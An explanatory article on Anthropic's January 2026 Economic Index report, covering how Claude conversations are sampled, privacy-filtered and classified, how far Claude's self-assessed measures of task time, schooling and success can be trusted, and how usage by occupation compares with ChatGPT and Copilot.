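# Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report: how Claude is used across occupations and countries

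## What the January 2026 report is and what data it uses

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on what people and businesses use Claude for. Claude is a family of AI models developed by Anthropic, a US company, and the reports draw on the company's own usage records. The fourth report, *The Anthropic Economic Index report: Economic primitives*, appeared on 15 January 2026. Ruth Appel, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory led the work and wrote the report with four colleagues. The "primitives" are five basic measures of a conversation, including how complex the task was and whether Claude completed it.

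Anthropic (2026) says the Index is meant to identify AI's economic effects early, so that researchers and policymakers have time to prepare. Much of the earlier research was forecasting. Economists treated an occupation as a bundle of tasks, then asked human raters or language models which of those tasks AI could do. The first report in the series, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, also treated occupations as bundles of tasks, but counted which tasks appeared in real conversations. These counts can differ from the forecasts. For instance, forecasters had expected heavy use in healthcare, which Handa and colleagues did not find. However, every count depends on who one company's customers are, and Anthropic cautions that the Index reflects patterns in Claude usage and not the labor market as a whole.

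The first report came out in February 2025. The second is dated 27 March 2025, and its data is in Anthropic's public data store, *EconomicIndex* (2025). The third, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, came out on 15 September 2025 and added data on countries, US states and requests that reach Claude from other software. January's report was the fourth. A fifth came out on 24 March 2026 and a sixth in June, for which Anthropic (2026) replaced week-long samples with continuous sampling and added a survey of users. No newer report seems to have appeared by mid-November 2026, when Anthropic's dashboard for the Index was still dated 26 June. The company has since published other economic research outside the Index, such as a study of its own workforce by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, and an analysis of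 scientific use that the news site EconoTimes covered in *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

### How a conversation becomes a data point

In a hypothetical example, a bookkeeper's script for totaling invoices in a spreadsheet stops with an error message. She pastes the script into Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, and after three exchanges it runs again.

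Anthropic (2026) drew one million Claude.ai conversations at random from a single week, then removed possible violations of its safety rules. It sampled conversations rather than people, so someone who opened thirty chats that week had thirty chances of being selected. This could skew the results toward occupations that use short, frequent chats, especially programming. Handa and colleagues checked for this in the first report by counting accounts instead of conversations, and the results across occupational groups hardly changed.

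Claude, not a researcher, then reads the transcript and answers set questions about it, inside a system that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe in *Clio* (2024). As a first privacy protection, Clio instructs the model to summarize what the user wanted while leaving out anything private. For the bookkeeper, that might give "fix an error in a spreadsheet script", without her name, her firm's name or its clients' names. Clio then groups similar summaries and discards groups to which too few people contributed. The model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again told to omit private details, and a final check removes any description that still contains some. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of Clio's privacy, explains that this check scores each description from 1, for direct identifiers such as names, to 5, for purely general content.

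These privacy protections carry no mathematical guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that formal standards such as differential privacy, which provably limits what an output can reveal about any one person, are hard to apply to free text. They relied on tests instead, and an audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final groups.

The same design makes the Index hard for outsiders to check, since they can't read a transcript and dispute its label. Even Anthropic's researchers read raw Claude.ai conversations only in small validation sets, drawn from chats that users submitted with feedback. Anthropic later addressed part of this problem in a pilot, described in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), in which three outside groups designed their own studies and the company ran the data collection. Anthropic acknowledged there that the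 analyses AI labs publish often answer the lab's questions rather than those of outside researchers.

### From a task to an occupation

To match conversations to occupational tasks, the Index uses O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the work of each occupation in nearly 20,000 short task statements. The list was too long for one prompt, so Handa and colleagues had Claude arrange it as a tree with 12 broad categories, 474 narrower ones and 19,530 tasks at the lowest level. A model first checks whether a conversation could involve an occupational task. If it could, Claude picks the best option at each level of the tree until it reaches a single task.

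The bookkeeper's chat would go into the branch for information technology, then perhaps to "Program and debug computer systems and machinery", and end at modifying software to correct errors, the most common task in the November 2025 data. The chat gets only one label, even if several would fit. Handa and colleagues also tried allowing up to three labels per conversation and got similar results.

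They then checked 150 matches by hand and judged 95% acceptable at the top level of the hierarchy, 91% at the middle level and 86% at the level of single tasks.

A second test, on a different sample, gave weaker results. Anthropic had Claude sort whole groups of similar conversations instead of individual ones, and compared how much use each method found. The two methods agreed closely for broad occupational categories, with a correlation of at least 0.95, but the correlation fell as low as 0.70 for single occupations and 0.47 for single tasks. Some of that disagreement is probably harmless, because O*NET contains many near-duplicates, and it matters little which of two debugging tasks a conversation is assigned to. Still, figures for groups of occupations can be trusted much more than figures for single tasks. These checks also date from the first report. The January report used a newer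 model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to sort conversations, and Anthropic says that changing the model tends to alter the classifications modestly.

The report then assigns each task's conversations to the occupations that perform it. If several occupations share a task, the report divides the conversations equally among them, so 300 conversations on a task shared by three occupations add 100 to each. The occupations belong to 22 major groups in the US government's Standard Occupational Classification, such as "Computer and Mathematical" or "Office and Administrative Support". The bookkeeper's broken script therefore adds slightly to the count for computer and mathematical work, though she has never held a job in that field.

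The labels in the Index describe tasks and don't identify the user's job. Handa and colleagues give the example of nutrition questions, which come from both dietitians and people planning their own meals. In the November 2025 sample, the group that covers teachers and librarians consists mostly of conversations about coursework and writing teaching materials, so many of these users are presumably students. Claude classified only 46% of the Claude.ai conversations as being for work.

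Anthropic also leaves out any cell of the data, such as a task, a country or a task within a country, that has fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than 5 accounts. Rare tasks may therefore be missing, and a task with 14 conversations in a million looks the same in the published data as one that nobody brought to Claude. A little over 3,000 O*NET tasks appear in the Claude.ai data.

The report also uses "request clusters", which the system forms directly from users' requests, without a list of occupations. The bookkeeper's chat might fall in a cluster about debugging and developing software. The minimum for these clusters is much higher, at 500 conversations and 250 accounts.

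### Two samples from one week

The bookkeeper's chat belongs to the first of two samples, the Claude.ai data, which covers the Free, Pro and Max plans. Anthropic calls it consumer data because it mostly reflects individual users. It excludes the Team and Enterprise plans, which organizations buy for their staff. The sample therefore includes freelancers who pay for Pro but leaves out some of the most ordinary office use of Claude.

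The second sample, the API data, holds one million records from the programming interface through which other software sends requests to Claude. It includes only traffic that comes directly to Anthropic, most of it from businesses. Each record is one prompt and one response. If the bookkeeper had used an accounting program with Claude built in, her three rounds would have reached Anthropic as three separate requests with nothing to link them, and the sample might have included only the second. A record can therefore begin and end in the middle of a job, which affects every comparison between the samples. Anthropic took a million records from each channel regardless of how much traffic each has, so readers cannot simply average a percentage from one sample with a percentage from the other.

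Both samples cover 13 to 20 November 2025. Most of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic released the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 just after that week.

The data also cover only one week, which may not represent the whole year. When Anthropic repeated the analysis for 5 to 12 February 2026, coursework had dropped from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, which Anthropic attributed partly to winter holidays in some countries. A change of a few percentage points between two reports may therefore be due as much to the time of year as to changes in AI use.

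The models have advanced much further. METR, a group that tests AI systems, estimated that Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about two hours. For Opus 4.5, the estimate was about five hours. By June 2026, Anthropic was describing Claude models that work on their own for hours. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour its employees worked.

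### Main findings

For that week in November 2025, Anthropic reported these main results:

- The ten most common tasks made up 24% of Claude.ai conversations and 32% of API records. Most of them had to do with coding.
- On Claude.ai, people worked with Claude or learned from it in 52% of conversations and handed the task over in 45%.
- Claude judged that it had completed the task in 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API records, with lower rates for longer tasks.
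- Across all the reports to date, 49% of occupations had seen Claude used for at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36% in the first report.
- The tasks that appear in the Claude.ai data call for an estimated 14.4 years of schooling on average, against 13.2 for all tasks in the US economy.
- Allowing for failed tasks lowers the estimated gain in US labor productivity growth from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 on the Claude.ai data and 1.0 on the API data.
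- Across countries, 1% higher GDP per person goes with about 0.7% more Claude use per person. Among US states, use per person was evening out, at a pace that would bring them level in two to five years.

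## How Claude measured its own use, and how far the measures can be trusted

Most of these findings depend on judgments that Claude made while reading transcripts. Claude answered nine questions about each conversation, and Anthropic groups the answers into five "economic primitives": task complexity, human and AI skills, use case, AI autonomy and task success. Nobody timed the users or asked them afterwards whether the work had turned out well.

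### The nine questions

Three of the questions concern complexity. An O*NET label such as debugging can cover fixing one line or overhauling a whole program, so Claude estimates how long the task would take a person without AI and how long the user spent on it with Claude, and notes whether the conversation contained more than one task. Another three concern skills: whether the user could have done the task without Claude, how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand the user's prompts, and how many to understand Claude's replies. There is one question each on use case, autonomy and success. Claude classifies the conversation as work, coursework or personal, rates from 1 to 5 how much decision-making the user left to it, and judges whether it completed the task.

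Anthropic adapted the prompts for the two time estimates, with minimal changes, from Tamkin and McCrory (2025), *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*. In the original prompts, Claude estimates "how many hours a competent professional would need", assuming that this person already has the right knowledge, background information and tools. It then estimates "how many minutes the user spent", including time spent reading, thinking, typing and reviewing, as well as running code outside the chat if that bears directly on the task.

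The speedup therefore compares a hypothetical professional's time with the actual user's. When the bookkeeper from the earlier example gets her spreadsheet script repaired, the human-only time is what a competent programmer would need, perhaps half an hour, even if she would have needed a whole day. Tamkin and McCrory point out that this could understate the gain, since hiring a professional and explaining the job also take time. It could also overstate the gain if Claude's work is worse than the professional's.

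The schooling questions are also narrower than they may seem. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026), which accompanies the published figures, describes one of them as the education required for the task, but the report defines it as the education needed to understand the prompt. These can differ a lot: "Can my landlord do this?" is easy to read, but answering it may require a lawyer. The average prompt in the Claude.ai data required 12.2 years of schooling to understand. The figure of 14.4 years among the main findings comes from a separate model, which predicts schooling from the wording of O*NET tasks.

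Autonomy differs from automation, which the Index had tracked since its first report. Automation depends on how much back-and-forth there is, while autonomy depends on how many decisions Claude makes along the way. Anthropic's example is a request to translate a paragraph into French. This is automation because the user hands over the whole task and gets it back in one go, but it involves little autonomy because the original text settles most of what the translation should contain. Consistent with this distinction, Anthropic found in its June 2026 report that autonomy was lowest in calculations, translations and question-answering, and high in building websites, games and presentations.

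### Software requests and personal requests compared

Appel and colleagues compared two of the broadest request clusters to show what the measures can distinguish. One covers developing and debugging software (about 148,000 conversations), and the other covers managing one's personal life and everyday tasks (about 26,000).

| Claude's estimate | All Claude.ai data | Software development | Personal life management |
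|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only time | 3.1 hours | 3.3 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Time with Claude | 15.4 minutes | 15.8 minutes | 14.7 minutes |
| More than one task | 9% | 8% | 10% |
| User could have done it alone | 88% | 82% | 96% |
| Schooling needed to read the prompts | 12.2 years | 13.8 years | 9.1 years |
| Schooling needed to read the replies | 12.2 years | 13.8 years | 9.4 years |
| Work use | 46% | 64% | 17% |
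| AI autonomy (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Task success | 67% | 61% | 78% |

By these measures, the personal requests are shorter, easier to read and more often successful. Appel and colleagues see this as part of a general pattern in which Claude succeeds less often when a task needs specialized knowledge and the user couldn't easily have done it alone.

That may well be right, but failure is also easier to see in software. When a program still crashes, the user often comes back with another error message, which Claude can read. An unrealistic household budget may not fail until weeks later, and the user may never mention it. This difference could explain some of the 17-point gap in success, but the averages can't show how much.

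Tasks in both the software and personal clusters take around 15 minutes with Claude. Dividing the average estimated time without AI by the average time with Claude gives a speedup of about 12.5 times for software and 7.3 times for personal requests. Nearly all of that difference comes from Claude's estimates of how long a professional would take without AI. Any error in those estimates makes the speedup wrong by the same proportion.

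### How Anthropic checked the answers

Anthropic drafted several possible measures and compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's. For Claude.ai, it used the small set of chats that users had submitted with feedback. For the API, it used internal data and synthetic data (records generated for testing). Anthropic acknowledges that neither source fully represents real traffic. For example, people may be most likely to send feedback when an answer is very good or very bad, and those chats are probably easier to grade than average.

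The team then reworded some questions and dropped others that performed poorly. In some cases, including task success, a simple question matched the human ratings better than a detailed one. The team also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They kept it only for the two time estimates and autonomy, where it helped substantially, so Claude judges task success without writing out its reasoning first.

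Anthropic concluded that all nine measures were "directionally accurate", but the report doesn't give the number of transcripts compared or the rate of agreement. The first report gave such figures for its matching of conversations to tasks. They would be more useful for task success, because more depends on that measure.

Anthropic also checked one of the schooling measures against US government statistics. For each occupation, it compared the average schooling needed to read the prompts for that occupation's tasks with the share of workers who hold at least a bachelor's degree. The two rise together, which is decent evidence that Claude ranks occupations sensibly. The comparison can't show whether 12.2 years is the right average, because the government figures measure the share of graduates, not years of schooling. Anthropic suspects that Claude somewhat underestimates the schooling behind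 many tasks. The chart also plots only the averages of 20 groups of data, so it doesn't show how far individual occupations fall from the line.

### The test on 1,000 software tickets

Before the January report, Tamkin and McCrory put the time estimates through a harder test. They took 1,000 tasks from a collection of software tickets, which are entries where programmers describe a bug to fix or a feature to build. The tickets came from open-source projects and recorded how long the developers had expected each task to take and how long it took. Tamkin and McCrory gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 only each ticket's title and description and asked it to estimate the time in hours.

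Tamkin and McCrory first checked whether the estimates put the tasks in the right order. The developers' estimates had a rank correlation of 0.50 and Claude's had 0.44, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance. That is a good result for Claude, because the developers knew the code and had seen how long similar tasks took.

Claude compared less well with the developers on the second measure, the ordinary correlation between the logarithms of estimated and actual times, which also reflects whether one task took twice as long as another or twenty times as long. The developers scored 0.67 and Claude 0.46. Squaring these correlations shows that the developers' estimates account for about 45% of the variation in the logarithms of actual times, and Claude's for about 21%. Tamkin and McCrory describe Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers' own, which is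 fair for the order of the tasks but generous for their relative lengths. Giving Claude ten examples with their true times made little difference. Its rank correlation fell to 0.39 and its log correlation rose to 0.48.

Claude also tended to overestimate the length of short tasks and underestimate that of long ones, with an overall lean toward overestimates. Anyone guessing from a title and a short description would be expected to make some of these errors, since the safest guess is near the middle. If Claude does the same with chat transcripts, the real differences between long and short tasks are larger than the published ones, and the estimates of 3.3 hours for software and 1.8 for personal requests may be too close together.

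It isn't clear how well the results of the ticket test apply to chats. For tickets, Claude had to give a number with no explanation. For chats, it reads the entire exchange, including the finished work, and reasons for a few sentences before answering, so its estimates could be better. But the test covered only programming, and it didn't cover estimates of the time users spend with Claude. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that they lack real-world data to validate Claude's estimates from conversations.

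Anthropic also tested whether the wording of the question mattered. On 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share, it asked Claude about either an "employee with appropriate skills" or a "skilled professional". The answers to the two versions correlated at 0.89 to 0.93. Claude's estimates are therefore stable, which is necessary for a useful measure, but they could still be consistently wrong.

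### Why the average task takes 3.1 hours in one study and 1.4 in the other

Tamkin and McCrory found an average human-only time of 1.4 hours in a sample of 100,000 Claude.ai conversations from fall 2025. The January report used nearly the same prompt on a sample from later that fall and found an average of 3.1 hours. Neither study explains the difference.

The most likely cause is the method of averaging. Tamkin and McCrory noticed that Claude sometimes produces extreme estimates, such as years of human work for a programming task. To limit their effect, they took the median (middle) estimate for each O*NET task, then averaged those medians, giving more weight to common tasks. The January figure seems to be a plain average over all conversations, so extreme estimates count in full.

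Suppose Claude reads five chats about the same task and estimates them at 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 12 hours. The median is 1 hour, but the average is 3 hours because of the 12-hour estimate, which could be a long chat or a bad guess.

Other things could have contributed, including the small changes to the prompt and the difference in samples. People are unlikely to have started bringing Claude much longer tasks. When Anthropic repeated the January measurements on data from February 2026, average human-only time had fallen by only about two minutes, so the figure seems stable when the method stays the same.

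The apparent benefit of AI depends heavily on which average is used. Tamkin and McCrory reported that Claude cut the time for a task by about 80%, a fivefold speedup. The January averages, 3.1 hours without AI and 15.4 minutes with it, give a speedup of about twelvefold. Anthropic also publishes medians, which are a better starting point for most purposes.

### Claude as the judge of Claude

Soon after the report came out, a reader on the technology forum Hacker News asked whether there had been any human verification or whether everyone was "just taking Claude's word for it". There had been some, as described above, but the objection is serious. Anthropic sells Claude, wrote the questions and chose which versions of them to keep. In most of the conversations, the same model did the work and graded it.

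A model that grades its own work can repeat its mistakes. If Claude wrongly told a user that a tax deduction applied, it would probably also grade that answer as correct. A human grader with access to the tax code could catch the error, and so might a different AI model, though different models can make the same mistakes.

The grades don't look deliberately inflated to flatter Anthropic's product. Claude graded itself as having failed, or at least not clearly succeeded, in a third of the Claude.ai conversations and about half of the API records, and it gave itself below-average marks for software, one of its main uses. It could still have overrated its success unintentionally, since the reported rate of 67% on Claude.ai would also be compatible with a true rate of 50%.

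Even a better grader would have no record of what happens after the chat ends. Claude records a success because the bookkeeper's script runs again. If the script now leaves out one column of invoices, she may find out at the end of the month, but the data will still show a success. Claude could also record a failure when the user succeeded. Some users stop replying because they have what they need and others because they have given up, and their transcripts can look identical.

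Anthropic concedes that its speedup estimates leave out time spent checking and refining Claude's output after the chat, and that they probably overstate current productivity effects to some degree. Randomized trials, in which researchers assign some people to work with AI and others to work without it, have usually found smaller savings. Tamkin and McCrory list results of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and some in which AI made people slower. The figure for the median conversation in their own data is 84%. The trials mostly tested older models and narrower tasks, so error in the estimates doesn't explain the whole gap. Users also presumably bring Claude tasks where they expect it to help.

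By June 2026 Anthropic had begun to collect evidence from outside the conversations, surveying about 9,700 users and linking their answers to their usage. Of those surveyed, 86% reported gains in speed and 69% in the quality of their work. This is some evidence that people find the product useful. But the survey can't show how often the success label is right, because the respondents were regular users who described their work in general and didn't grade the particular conversations that Claude had graded.

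### What "directionally accurate" allows

Anthropic is very confident that the measures are directionally accurate, meaning that a conversation with a higher schooling score is likely to be more complex, but it says that "none of the measures should be taken as exact or definitive". It also argues that several noisy measures can be informative together, and that the relationships among them are intuitive and consistent.

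Consistency among the measures is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems. Noisy measures correct one another only if their errors are independent, and here one model produces all of them from the same transcript. If Claude judges a chat difficult because of its technical vocabulary, it may give the chat a long human-only time, a high schooling score and a lower chance of success. The measures would then agree even where all of them were wrong. Checks against outside data, such as the ticket times and the workers' degrees, avoid this problem and deserve more weight.

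The measures are most reliable for comparing groups. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude recognizes 90% of real successes and mistakes 30% of failures for successes. The reported success rate is then 30% plus 0.6 times the true rate. A reported 61% for software would mean a true rate of about 52%, and a reported 78% for personal requests would mean 80%. Personal requests still rank higher, but the true gap is 28 percentage points and the reported gap is 17.

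This works only if Claude makes the same kinds of mistakes in both groups. If it overlooks more failures in personal chats, because users don't report them, the true gap could be smaller than 17 points, or even zero. Comparing similar work, such as two kinds of programming, is therefore safer than comparing programming with advice about daily life.

Trends are usable under similar conditions, as long as the method stays fixed. The two-minute fall in human-only time between November and February was statistically significant, but almost any difference would be in samples this large. The significance test accounts for chance in which conversations were sampled, but not for errors in Claude's reading of them. Changes in the product also make trends harder to interpret. In November 2025, the average prompt and the average reply required the same amount of schooling to understand. In the June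 2026 report, replies required about a year more than prompts. Claude may have started writing more elaborately, but the June figures also include Cowork, an Anthropic product for longer tasks that Claude carries out more independently, and the company had changed its data pipeline in the meantime.

Exact levels have the least support. The checks don't confirm that Claude succeeds 67% of the time, or that the average task would take a professional 3.1 hours. Anthropic nonetheless relies on levels in some of its best-known results. It multiplies time savings by success rates to revise its estimate of productivity growth, and it estimates the task length at which Claude succeeds half the time. Both results would change if Claude graded itself more strictly, even if every ranking stayed the same.

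## Which occupations' tasks Claude is used for

The January report matches conversations to O*NET tasks and counts how many fall under each. More than 3,000 tasks appeared in the Claude.ai data for November 2025, but the ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations. If people had used Claude equally for every task, any ten would have accounted for about 0.3%. The most common task, modifying software to correct errors, made up 6% of the sample, or about 60,000 conversations. Tasks outside the top ten averaged at most about 250 conversations each.

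Use became slightly more concentrated over the year. The ten most common tasks made up 21% of use in January 2025, 23% in August and 24% in November. In the API data, their share rose faster, from 28% in August to 32% in November, and correcting software errors made up one record in ten. Anthropic suggests that the highest-value uses continue to generate outsized economic value even as models become more capable. That may be true, but the number of requests doesn't measure their value, since a company could gain more from a hundred good market analyses than from ten thousand small bug fixes.

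The top-ten figure also depends on how O*NET divides up work, and use would look more concentrated if O*NET merged its near-duplicate tasks. For example, its list has two nearly identical statements about modifying software to correct errors. In the September 2025 report, Appel and colleagues found that one had risen from 2.5% to 3.8% of conversations while the other had fallen from 4.8% to 2.7%. Users' requests probably hadn't changed in a way that matched the difference in wording. Seven debugging tasks, including these two, made up 13.3% of conversations in August 2025, so the 6% for November's most common task probably understates how much debugging people do with Claude.

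### Shares by occupational group

Grouping tasks by occupation avoids most of this problem, because near-duplicates usually fall into the same group. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 34% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025, down from 36% in August and a peak of 40% in March. Education and library tasks came second, and their share grew from 9% in January to 12% in August and 15% in November.

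Some of the growth in education may be seasonal, since August falls in the summer holidays in much of the world and November in term time. But the August share was already higher than in the first report, whose data came from December 2024 and January 2025, so the school calendar probably doesn't explain all of the growth. Teachers may also have contributed, since Appel and colleagues found that tasks about developing instructional materials had grown from 0.2% to 1.5% of conversations by August.

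Arts, design and media tasks, about a tenth of conversations, declined steadily in earlier reports and then rose between August and November. Anthropic attributes the rise mainly to copyediting and to writing and refining fiction. Science tasks rose from 6% to 7% by August and then fell. Business and financial tasks fell from 6% to 3% by August, and management tasks from 5% to 3%. Changes of about a percentage point may reflect the switch to a newer sorting model between reports rather than changes in how people use Claude.

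The mix of occupations whose tasks people use Claude for is very different from the mix of US jobs. Computer and mathematical occupations employ 4% of US workers, according to figures that Anthropic published in June 2026, so their tasks' share of Claude.ai conversations in November was more than eight times their share of jobs. This compares worldwide conversations with US jobs, but no plausible difference between countries would explain the whole gap. Transportation, food preparation and construction are underrepresented.

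Managers hold 7% of US jobs, and management tasks made up only 4% of Claude sessions in the June report. Yet 23% of respondents to Anthropic's survey said they worked in management. Anthropic attributes this gap to managers using Claude for things other than managing, such as writing a document or analyzing a spreadsheet. A low share for an occupation's tasks therefore doesn't mean that few people in that occupation use Claude. By contrast, roughly 30% of respondents worked in computing, close to that field's share of use. The survey covered only regular users who chose to answer, but it suggests that professionals do much of the coding done with Claude.

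### Why the January report has two figures for computing

In the first chapter of the January report, computer and mathematical tasks make up 34% of Claude.ai conversations and 46% of API records. In the second chapter, the figures for the same week are 36% and 52%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

The figures probably differ because the two chapters divide by different totals. In its data documentation, Anthropic defines a task's share as a percentage of all conversations, but an occupational group's share as a percentage of "classified" tasks, which leaves out conversations that Claude couldn't match to a task. If about 6% of Claude.ai conversations and 12% of API records had no match, the second pair of figures would be higher by about the observed difference. Other groups differ in similar proportions. Education is 15% in one chapter and 16% in the other on Claude.ai, and office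 work is 13% and 15% in the API data. The first chapter's series is better for trends because it goes back to the earlier reports.

### The change in mix by February 2026

The ten most common tasks' share of Claude.ai conversations rose three percentage points between January and November 2025. It then fell five points in three months, according to Anthropic's March 2026 report.

| Claude.ai | November 2025 | February 2026 |
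|---|---|---|
| Ten most common tasks | 24% | 19% |
| Personal use | 35% | 42% |
| Coursework | 19% | 12% |
| Work | 46% | 46% |
| Average wage attached to tasks | $49.3 an hour | $47.9 an hour |

The work share for February is what is left after subtracting personal use and coursework. It hardly changed, so the main shift was from coursework to personal use.

To calculate the wage figure, Anthropic assigns each conversation the average hourly pay of US workers who do the matching task, whoever the user is. A personal question can therefore be assigned a wage too. Anthropic attributes the figure's fall of about 3% mostly to an increase in simple factual questions, such as those about sports results and the weather, and to a decrease in coding. The fall doesn't mean that anyone's pay fell or that Claude became less useful for well-paid work.

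Anthropic interprets the February changes as an adoption curve, in which early adopters use a technology for a few valuable purposes, such as coding, and later adopters use it for a much wider range. Differences between old and new accounts support this. Personal matters made up 44% of the newest users' conversations, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. Requests from the longest-standing users included AI research, startup fundraising and work with git, a tool for tracking changes to code. Newer users were more likely to ask for haikus, sports scores and party food.

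But the adoption curve explains the previous year less well. Appel and colleagues described Claude's consumer base as broadening during the first eight months of 2025, yet the top ten tasks' share of use rose. Newer users' activity as a group wasn't more varied either. Their top ten tasks made up 22.2% of their use, compared with 20.7% for people who had joined at least six months earlier. The newer users' arrival could still make total use more varied, because the two groups' most common tasks may differ.

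Anthropic mentions several other possible explanations for the February figures, including that students in some countries were on winter break. If those students had stopped asking about coursework and nothing else had changed, the drop in coursework from 19% to 12% would have raised personal use from 35% to 38% and work from 46% to 50%, because the total would have shrunk. Personal use actually reached 42%, so on this rough calculation holidays explain about three points of the seven-point rise. They could explain more if students used the free time to chat about other things.

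New sign-ups probably explain some of the rest. Anthropic says that sign-ups increased from around February and brought in more casual users. This could reflect the adoption curve or a brief surge of curiosity, and one week of data can't show which. But even people who had joined a year earlier had a higher share of personal use in February than the average for all users in November, so existing users had probably changed what they asked about as well.

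Coding was also moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, whose requests appear in the API sample. That makes Claude.ai look less technical even if the same programmers are doing the same work. The size of this effect is hard to tell because the March figures conflict. Anthropic says computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February, about the same as in November. It also says their share had fallen by 18% since August, when it was 36%, which would put it at about 30%. The June report's figure of roughly 30% fits the second statement better.

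Weekends don't explain the shift, since both samples ran from a Thursday to the following Thursday. In the June report, Anthropic found that personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% on weekends. If every day had equal traffic, the weekly average would be about 39%, between the November and February levels. The February jump may therefore have been partly temporary, though the comparison is loose because the June data include Cowork. The change in who uses Claude looks more lasting, because in June Anthropic still found that its most recent users brought tasks from lower-paid occupations.

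### How ChatGPT and Copilot compare

Claude's heavy use for coding is unusual among the big chatbots. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 36% of Claude.ai conversations in August 2025. On ChatGPT, programming made up 4.2% of messages in June 2025, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of usage data. The largest category on ChatGPT was practical guidance at 29%, followed by writing and seeking information at 24% each.

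These categories don't match exactly. The O*NET group covers more than programming, and the ChatGPT figures count messages while Anthropic counts conversations, but neither difference seems large enough to explain a gap of more than eightfold. Both sets of figures also exclude separate coding products. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, leaves out business accounts and the coding tool Codex, and OpenAI says the data therefore probably underrepresents business and technical use. The Claude.ai figures have the same bias, yet coding is still prominent in them.

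Paid work also seems to make up a larger share of Claude.ai use than of ChatGPT use. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summarizes an OpenAI study of 1.1 million messages in which the non-work share rose from 53% to 73% in a year, leaving 27% for work by mid-2025. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) quotes a different OpenAI figure of 37.3% for work. Both are below Claude.ai's 46%.

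The Australian study shows why such comparisons need caution. It classified 61.1% of the Australian conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, as work. That share is further from OpenAI's own figure for ChatGPT than Claude.ai's share is, even though it describes the same product. OpenAI's random samples of its own traffic are better evidence of typical use than WildChat, but a ten-point difference between two companies' figures could easily come from how they choose and label conversations.

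*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) is more comparable because it uses the same three categories as Anthropic. The personal share of ChatGPT conversations ranged from 55% in Nigeria to 64% in Brazil, with Pakistan and India in between. Even Claude.ai's February figure of 42% is well below that range. Writing was the most common kind of work conversation in all four countries, while computing is the largest occupational group on Claude.ai.

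The move toward personal use, by contrast, is common to all three chatbots. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes a steady decline in work-related messages on consumer ChatGPT between July 2024 and December 2025, and OpenAI (2026) found that the balance between work and personal use in the first quarter of 2026 was still in line with past trends. Personal use was also rising in all four countries above. Costa-Gomes and colleagues analyzed 37.5 million Microsoft Copilot conversations from January to September 2025, excluding business accounts. Among the most common topics, programming fell the most relative to other topics over those months, and society, culture and history rose the most.

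Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest two causes: new users with less technical interests, and existing users who found more things to ask about. Anthropic's adoption-curve explanation emphasizes new users. On ChatGPT, changes among existing users mattered more, because most of the shift toward personal use happened within groups of people who had joined at the same time. The same may be true of Claude, but Anthropic would need to follow the same accounts over several months to find out.

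People use other chatbots for education too. Tutoring made up roughly 10% of ChatGPT messages in mid-2025, close to the 12% share for education and library tasks on Claude.ai that August. School subjects became less common on Copilot during the summer, which supports Anthropic's view that holidays affect its coursework figures.

Copilot use also varied by device. Health was the most common topic on phones at every hour of the day, while work and career came first on computers between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. The Copilot study ranks topics without giving their percentages, so it can't show whether Copilot users code less than Claude users. Its results do suggest that a chatbot's mix of uses can change when more people open it on a phone, even if each person's needs stay the same.

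## How consumer conversations differ from API traffic

Anthropic compared samples of Claude.ai conversations and API traffic from November 2025. In chat products such as Claude.ai, a person types a message and reads the reply. In API traffic, software sends the request and often uses the reply directly, so there may be no person reading either one.

| Claude's label or estimate | Claude.ai | API |
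|---|---|---|
| Work use | 46% | 74% |
| Directive use (a task handed over with little back-and-forth) | 32% | 64% |
| Human-only time | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Time with AI | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Task success | 67% | 49% |
| Computer and mathematical tasks | 36% | 52% |
| Office and administrative tasks | 8% | 15% |
| Education and library tasks | 16% | 4% |
| Arts, design and media tasks | 11% | 6% |

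About half of the API traffic is programming, and much of the rest is routine office work. The request clusters include writing personalized sales emails to other businesses (0.47% of records), analyzing business emails and drafting replies (0.28%), building and maintaining invoice-processing systems (0.24%), sorting emails into predefined labels (0.23%) and scheduling meetings and appointments (0.16%). Together these five make up about 1.4% of the million records. The share of office and administrative tasks had risen three percentage points since August, which Anthropic takes as a sign that businesses are automating routine back-office work.

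Some API work is complex. Security analysis, software testing and code review are common in the API data, and their prompts are among those that take the most schooling to read. Claude.ai has more tutoring and creative work, and more conversations in small categories such as healthcare and social service, where people ask for advice on personal matters.

API customers hand over whole tasks twice as often as Claude.ai users, but they leave fewer of the decisions to Claude. A company that uses the API to sort email, for example, has already chosen the labels. Claude.ai users give Claude slightly more autonomy as tasks get more complex, and they give it more than API customers do at every level of complexity.

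### One exchange compared with a whole conversation

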